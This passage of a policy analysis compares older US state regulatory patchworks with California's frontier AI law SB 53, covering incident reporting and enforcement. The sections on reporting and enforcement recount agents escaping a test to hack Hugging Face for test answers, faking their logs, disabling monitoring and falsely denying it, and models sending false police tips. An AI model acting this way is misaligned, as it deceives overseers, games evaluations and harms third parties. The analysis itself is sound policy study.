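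Seven interviews can show how a law might work, but not how often it does. Security officers also have an interest in saying that the law requires a bigger security budget. *Chief Security Officer Study*, the Berkeley team's own summary by Burstein, Mulligan and Thaw, describes as vast the set of laws that may affect such spending, which includes rules on company accounts, so it is hard to attribute the spending to breach laws alone. Winn (2009) noted a news report in which New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner claimed, without supporting data, that breach laws deter.

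There is also some evidence that companies comply only on paper. In *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Bisogni examined 445 notices that companies issued in 2014 and raised the possibility that many breaches went unreported. Bisogni also recommended stricter rules on what notices say, to stop companies from playing down the risk. A customer told that a company has "no evidence of misuse" may reasonably do nothing, even if the company barely looked for it.

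A company can't realistically avoid a state's data breach law by leaving the state. If it stops selling in Alabama, it still holds its old Alabama customers' data and must warn them if someone steals it.

### Privacy laws: opt-outs that sometimes do nothing

Researchers can test privacy laws more directly by asking a company to stop selling their data and seeing what happens. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, did this in 2020, a few months after California's law took effect. It sent 543 volunteers to the websites of 214 data brokers, with at least three people testing most sites. On 42.5 percent of the sites, at least one tester could not find the legally required link for opting out of data sales.

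In 2025 Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers by turning on the browser setting that sends an automatic opt-out. Twelve appeared to ignore the opt-out, since testers later saw those retailers' targeted ads on other sites. The sample was small, and ads are an indirect sign of what a company does with data. The test could also have missed violations, because a retailer can sell a customer list without the customer seeing a related ad.

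The two tests measured different things, so they do not show that compliance improved. They do suggest that, several years after the law took effect, many companies obey it but a large minority do not.

Companies often comply once officials contact them. California's attorney general said in July 2021 that 75 percent of businesses that received a warning letter under the state's privacy law fixed the problem within the 30 days then allowed. The first public penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million, partly because it had ignored browser opt-outs. In October 2025 the attorney general sued the streaming service Sling TV, which settled for $530,000 (California Attorney General, 2025). That was the office's fifth settlement under the law in more than five years of enforcement.

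Five settlements are few for a law that covers many thousands of businesses, but that count excludes warning letters and the fines issued by CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency. In 2025, CalPrivacy fined Honda $632,500 for making people give more personal information than necessary to opt out. Most other states give companies time to fix a violation before penalizing them, so much of their enforcement never becomes public.

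The attorney general's case against the health website Healthline, which paid $1.55 million in 2025, is an example of paper compliance. Healthline had an opt-out form and would have passed an inspection that checked only whether the form existed. But the state said the form did not work properly, so the company kept sharing data about visitors who had used it.

A strict privacy law can also keep a product out of a state. Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois, where companies need consent to collect face data and people can sue those that break the law. The dog uses face recognition to tell its owners apart. Sony could have built a consent process but decided that selling a niche product in Illinois was not worth the effort. A company with millions of users there would lose much more money by leaving.

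### Vehicle permits and the suspension of Cruise

A company cannot run a driverless service in California without a permit, which gives the state a power that breach and privacy laws usually lack. The state has also required companies to report collisions within ten days, and those testing vehicles to report each year how often the software or a safety driver had to end automated driving.

Those yearly counts show how a reporting rule can produce numbers of little use. A company that tested on quiet suburban roads could record fewer interruptions than one that tested in central San Francisco, even if its software was worse. Companies also had some discretion over which interruptions counted. Once a company moved from testing to commercial service, its cars no longer appeared in the count.

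The permit mattered more. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. The department said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to the federal vehicle regulator.

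Two days after California acted, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona, whose laws did not require it to. It then recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition.

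California's suspension of Cruise is the clearest case of a state halting a technology product and the halt spreading across the country. It also led to a specific safety fix. California was not the only cause, since federal regulators were also investigating Cruise, and the company had reason to stop without an order after its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, the other large operator in San Francisco, kept its permits and expanded, so the suspension did not drive the whole industry out of the state.

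Strict rules can also move a risk elsewhere. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco and refused to apply for a testing permit. California revoked the cars' registrations within days, and Uber took them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed the company. Fifteen months later one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The death might have happened under a California permit too, but California's rules did not cover tests in Arizona.

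It is unclear whether California's permits make cars safer in general. Waymo runs much the same software in San Francisco and Phoenix, so comparing the two states' crash rates would not isolate the effect of California's law. If California's scrutiny improves the software, Arizonans benefit too.

### What frontier developers have published

The leading developers voluntarily published safety policies before SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026, so the law only partly explains the new documents. The main change is that a large developer now breaks state law if it breaks its published framework.

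A developer can respond to a state law by keeping its legal promises separate from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In February 2026 it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Because that promise was not part of the compliance framework, the company could withdraw it without involving the state.

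KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, recently warned that many developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments. California's SB 53 has not stopped this, because it lets each developer choose most of its own commitments. The law may have contributed to the change, since a rule that punishes companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to promise less. But the warning does not prove this, as competition between developers is an obvious alternative explanation.

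The published documents have been useful to outsiders. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The group said OpenAI's own framework required safeguards for such a model, and that these were not in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

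The Midas Project made a second complaint in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Neither complaint had led to a public enforcement case under SB 53 by early December. The February dispute shows that a case might be difficult, because the attorney general would have to prove what an unclear sentence in a company's own document meant. Legislators also made two late changes that help developers, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10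 million to $1 million.

### Which incidents the state had to hear about

SB 53 also gives the state information through incident reports and developers' confidential summaries of the risks of using models internally. Large developers must send those summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months by default, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

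The office's first anonymised annual report is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so there was no official count of incidents in early December 2026. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report will go to the legislature and the governor, and even their version may leave out such details, according to CalMatters (2025).

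The hack of Hugging Face in July was the first major test of the reporting duty. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, had found a message board where they left notes for one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them.

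At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had reached a similar but more cautious view in July. Nobody was hurt, so the only reporting category left was the one for models that deceive their developer.

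Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. They doubted that the hack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law also requires. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing.

Investigators reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is stronger evidence of deception than officials had at the hearing. A regulator could now reasonably argue that the hack was reportable, although whether it met the requirement of a higher catastrophic risk would still be open to dispute.

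Other agent incidents became public over the following months. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had interfered with its monitoring.

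| Incident that became public in 2026 | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face | No, according to the state's emergency office |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | No, according to Mission Local |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database | Probably not, since there was no known injury or deception of OpenAI |
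| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |
| An Anthropic model got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |
| Agents working inside OpenAI suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | Possibly, if the state thought it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

The last incident most closely matches what the law describes. It happened during ordinary work, it weakened the company's monitoring, and OpenAI said one agent later falsely denied what it had done. If OpenAI reported it to California, the report would be confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting duty worked.

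Most of what the public knows about these events came from the companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. Voluntary disclosure let OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

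The record shows that developers could obey SB 53's reporting rule and still have no duty to report most of the year's known incidents. It does not show that they broke the rule. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Enforcement under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. Both laws are much older than SB 53 and apply to ordinary businesses.

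The state has already learned more through this investigation than OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to provide details of the rest and of answering subpoenas mainly with already public material and redacted copies of messages it had sent to others.

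No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The older laws offer remedies that suit this case. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. The fines are only $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a judge counted one violation per incident, the fines for 80 incidents would total about $400,000. But courts can count violations by the number of customers a company misled, which could make the total much larger.

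SB 53 may still help such lawsuits indirectly. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about monitoring and secure testing misled the public, and the complaint alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. Each safety framework that SB 53 requires a developer to publish gives courts more promises to compare with the company's conduct.

Other plaintiffs are also using general state law. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Unlike SB 53, that older statute lets some private plaintiffs seek court orders. Florida, which has no frontier law, sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Attorneys general from 15 states have also demanded information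 about the hack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). This pressure would remain if Congress displaced the frontier laws but left general state law alone.

### Has SB 53 made developers more careful?

Since the hack, OpenAI has taken safety measures that include more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. In August, according to Fortune, the company said that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached a threshold for dangerous cyber ability, and it paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. Supporters of frontier laws want this kind of restraint.

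It is unclear how much credit SB 53 deserves. OpenAI set the threshold itself, and after its models hacked another business, it had strong reasons to be careful even without a statute. The law may still have made it riskier for OpenAI to ignore its threshold. Separating the effects of the law and the scandal would require a developer that reached a similar threshold with neither, and there may never be one.

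The frontier laws also give developers little reason to withdraw. None of the three states can refuse permission to release a model, and a company would lose far more by leaving California's market than it spends on writing a framework. California's motor vehicle department stopped Cruise by suspending its permits 22 days after the crash. OpenAI needs no such permit, so Bonta would have to win a court order to restrict its testing.

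California's leaders have already decided the law is not enough. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says the agencies had until 16 November to make recommendations on mandatory outside checks, auditors placed inside companies, shutdown switches and wider incident reporting. Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

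SB 53 was meant to supply the evidence for better rules, but lawmakers are now writing those rules largely from company announcements, newspaper reports and a subpoena. The state's first annual incident report will be the first official evidence of which incidents the reporting requirement captures. If it lists few or no incidents for a year in which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, the law's definition of an incident is probably too narrow to give lawmakers the evidence they need.

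## How closely AI resembles the older cases

The four older patchworks are useful guides to AI regulation only if AI shares the features that shaped them. Two theories, both developed largely from environmental law, help identify those features. One explains when companies follow a strict state's rule outside that state, and the other explains when industry asks Congress to take over.

### When one state's rule spreads

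The California effect is named after the state's environmental rules and is most associated with David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley. Fox (2018), in *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment*, interviewed Vogel about car emission rules. California set the country's first emission standards in the early 1960s because cars caused an unusually large share of Los Angeles's smog. Carmakers tolerated the standards, which were mild and applied in only one state. When New York began to discuss its own, the industry asked for a federal law barring any state from having them.

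Congress gave the carmakers most of what they wanted. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) describes the 1967 law, which barred states from setting emission standards for new cars but let federal officials waive the ban for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, provided they copied them exactly. In 1990 it barred those states from forcing manufacturers to build a "third vehicle" that differed from both the California and federal versions.

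By 2019 about a dozen states had followed California, and together they bought about a third of all cars sold in the country. The Stanford University publication & the West concluded that California's rules had become the national standard in practice. But the 1990 amendment shows that Congress expected manufacturers to build two versions of their cars, so this best-known example of the California effect depended on more than factory costs. Federal law also helped. It let other states adopt California's rules but not add their own, which enlarged the market for cars that met California's standard. No such limit applies to AI, so Illinois could add audits to the requirements in California's frontier law.

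Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has set out more exactly when a strict rule spreads. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, studied the European Union, whose rules many companies follow worldwide, and identified five conditions:

1. The jurisdiction has a large market, so leaving costs a company more than complying. European rules on scrapping old cars hardly affected American carmakers, which sold almost none there.
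2. It has the capacity to regulate, including expert staff and the power to shut out companies that disobey.
3. It prefers strict rules.
4. It regulates something that can't leave. Consumers usually stay where they are, while companies can move money or a stock market listing.
5. Companies gain more from a single version than from using laxer rules elsewhere. Bradford calls such products non-divisible.

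Bradford (2021) said in the interview *The European Union in a globalised world* that the fifth condition, non-divisibility, "does the most analytical work". A product can be non-divisible because of cost, law or technology. Dow, for example, made all its chemicals meet European rules. When the European Union blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval became irrelevant, because two companies can't merge in only one part of the world. Film distributors, by contrast, can sell DVDs that play only in one region, and employers can pay different wages in each country.

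In 2014, Bradford's example of a technical obstacle was Google's difficulty separating Europeans' data from everyone else's. Bradford warned that companies might overcome such difficulties, and American companies have since done so to some extent with privacy. Some now treat Marylanders differently from other customers.

California's frontier AI law meets three of Bradford's conditions well. The state's market is too large to abandon. A developer that moved its training to Texas would still have Californian customers, whereas Uber could take its test cars out of the state, as it did in 2016. It also makes little sense for a developer to run separate safety programmes for California and Ohio. The law is much weaker on regulatory capacity and strictness, since no state official can keep a model off the market and leading developers already did most of what it requires. A law like this can easily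 reach the whole country without changing much of what developers do.

Bradford also noted that when one jurisdiction is stricter on one point and a second is stricter on another, a company that can't offer a different version of its product in each may end up following a combination stricter than either law. This already applies to frontier AI, where a developer that wants a single procedure would meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and undergo Illinois's audits.

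Automated-decision laws spread less easily, because an employer can send a notice in Colorado and not in Kansas. Companies could also run companion chatbots differently in each state, but concern for their reputation may discourage them. Bradford notes that some companies keep a single standard to avoid signalling that they care less about customers elsewhere. A company that blocked sexual content for children only in the states that required it would struggle to explain this to parents in other states.

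### When industry asks Congress to act

In 1985 the legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that state laws can lead industry to seek federal regulation. They traced the first major federal air pollution laws partly to the car and soft coal industries, which preferred one national rule to inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. *Timing and form of federal regulation*, which DeShazo wrote with Jody Freeman in 2007, starts from the 1985 article. DeShazo calls this kind of industry support for federal regulation "defensive preemption".

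Neither kind of AI law quite fits that description. The frontier laws are getting stricter, but they are consistent with one another. The laws on automated decisions are inconsistent, but Colorado has weakened its law, which was the strictest. Still, the carmakers sought federal action when New York had only talked about standards. OpenAI's warnings about "policy creep" similarly concern what states might add later.

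Demand for a federal law does not ensure that Congress will pass one. DeShazo and Freeman expected state climate rules to lead both industry and environmentalists to seek a federal law, and thought federal climate legislation would probably soon include tradable emission permits. By 2014 Congress had still not passed such a law. In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Johnston (2014) attributes both the success on air pollution and the failure on climate to regional self-interest. Heavily industrial states were already cutting their own pollution, and national minimum standards stopped cleaner, less developed states from luring away their factories. A carbon law would have put most states at a disadvantage because they depended on coal or gas for electricity.

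Johnston's theory is little help with frontier AI. New York's law covers developers based elsewhere, so New York's own companies would gain little if Congress extended the same duties to Texas, and few states have a frontier developer to protect. Companies asked for a single federal law on breach notification and privacy for years without getting one, so the 1985 argument seems better at explaining who lobbies Congress than what Congress does.

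### Six features compared

| | Regulated firms | Can the product differ by state? | Is the harm visible and traceable? | Federal regulator | Who guards entry? | What industry would accept for uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | Almost any business holding personal records | Yes | Hidden until the company gives notice | For some industries | Nobody | A duty to notify, limited to risky breaches |
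| Consumer privacy | Many thousands | Mostly | Rarely | The FTC, with general powers | Nobody | Data rights, without private lawsuits |
| Autonomous vehicles | About 100 makers and operators | Software yes; long-distance trucks only at high cost | Yes, usually | NHTSA, with binding powers | Motor vehicle departments in some states | Safety cases and federal crash reports |
| Telehealth | Clinicians, in very large numbers | Yes | Usually, by the patient | None for licensing | State licensing boards | No common offer; many clinicians defend state control |
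| Automated decisions and chatbots | Employers, landlords and lenders; fewer chatbot providers | Mostly | Bias rarely; chatbot harm often, though its cause is disputed | Agencies enforcing general law | Nobody | Notices, without a duty to prevent biased results |
| Frontier AI | A handful | Release yes; training and safety practice no | The developer usually knows first | A testing centre without binding powers | Nobody | Safety plans, incident reports and audits, without a veto on release |

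Automated-decision laws most resemble consumer privacy laws. Both cover thousands of ordinary businesses that can vary their practices by state, and both deal with harm that people rarely see. The important difference is that federal law already bans discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, so removing state laws on automated decisions would leave applicants with some protection. Removing state privacy laws without a replacement would leave most consumers with much less protection.

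Chatbots are closer to vehicles, because families can identify the victim and the company. The cause is harder to prove, though, because a robotaxi records its own crash, while a child's distress can have many causes besides a chatbot.

No older regime matches frontier AI on every feature in the table. Vehicles come closest on the number of firms, and driverless trucks on divisibility. But a developer could withhold a finished model from one state, as Sony withholds its robot dog from Illinois. A duty that applies only at release could therefore leave other states unaffected, while a duty on training would affect every customer.

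Frontier AI is closer to breach notification in how visible its harms are, because the company usually learns of the problem first. But breach letters go to people who can freeze their credit, while frontier incident reports go confidentially to state officials. The fall in identity theft that Romanosky's team attributed to breach laws is therefore weak evidence of what frontier reports can achieve.

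The strongest reason not to treat vehicles as a model for preempting AI laws is that cars already had a federal regulator when Congress preempted the states. In 1965 Congress gave federal officials power to set car emission standards, and in 1967 it barred the states from setting them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator and displace the state laws in one statute.

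Telehealth rules control who can enter the market, and medical boards and established doctors have reasons to keep them tight. The frontier AI laws instead put their heaviest duties on the largest companies, so newcomers face fewer requirements than established firms. AI has no close equivalent to the resistance that kept California out of the medical compact.

Frontier developers would also accept more in exchange for uniformity than most earlier industries. OpenAI has endorsed outside audits, while companies facing breach and privacy laws mostly sought weaker triggers or fewer lawsuits. The 1967 emissions law suggests a compromise that none of the main AI bills offers. The Senate reasoned that carmakers could manage with "only one potential variation" from the federal standard. For AI, Congress could set a national rule, let California exceed it, and let other states copy California exactly.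 Hung includes waivers among the ways to share authority over AI. Other states could not go beyond the national rule in their own ways, so Illinois could not have required audits unless California had done so first.

### Why the precedents may not transfer

The small number of frontier developers weakens the lessons from the older laws in two ways. First, Romanosky's team could compare states that passed breach laws in different years, but California's frontier law covers nearly all the leading developers at once, leaving no similar group without the law. Second, most shoppers benefit if most retailers honour a privacy opt-out, but a single frontier developer that doesn't follow its safety plan could cause the catastrophe that the laws are meant to prevent, even if all the others follow theirs.

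Under the older regimes, lawmakers and investigators also learned from serious but limited harms. ChoicePoint's breach prompted states to copy California, and crash reports led investigators to a fault in Avride's cars. The best objection to treating states as laboratories for frontier AI safety is that a state can't responsibly wait for an AI catastrophe to find out whether its rules work. That objection is weaker where states can learn from near misses, such as OpenAI's losses of control over its agents, but only if the law requires developers to report them.

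Car emission rules could give manufacturers time to prepare, because a state copying California must adopt the standard at least two years before the model year it covers. AI can change enough in less than two years to make a rule outdated. The Hugging Face hack, which state officials said SB 53 did not cover, came less than ten months after Newsom signed the law. Texas passed its AI law in 2025, and its next regular legislative session is in 2027.

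AI's speed of change is a reason for caution about early rules as well as late ones. Hung points to telecommunications, where early choices led to lasting market structures, and warns that standards set too soon may contain errors. The frontier laws reduce this risk by leaving much of the detail to developers' own plans, and New York's law also lets an office update its reporting rules.

AI is also harder to define than the subjects of the older laws, such as Social Security numbers and cars. Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional that a Missouri bill requiring people to disclose AI-made or AI-edited images could plausibly cover a camera's autofocus. This problem is worst for broad laws on AI use. The frontier laws avoid most of it by defining the models they cover by the number of computing operations used to train them.

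National security was at most a minor issue in the four older regimes. A state can judge whether a company sent its breach letters on time without classified information, but judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon may require information that only federal officials hold. This is a reason for federal testing but not for ending state reporting, since a developer could report to both levels of government.
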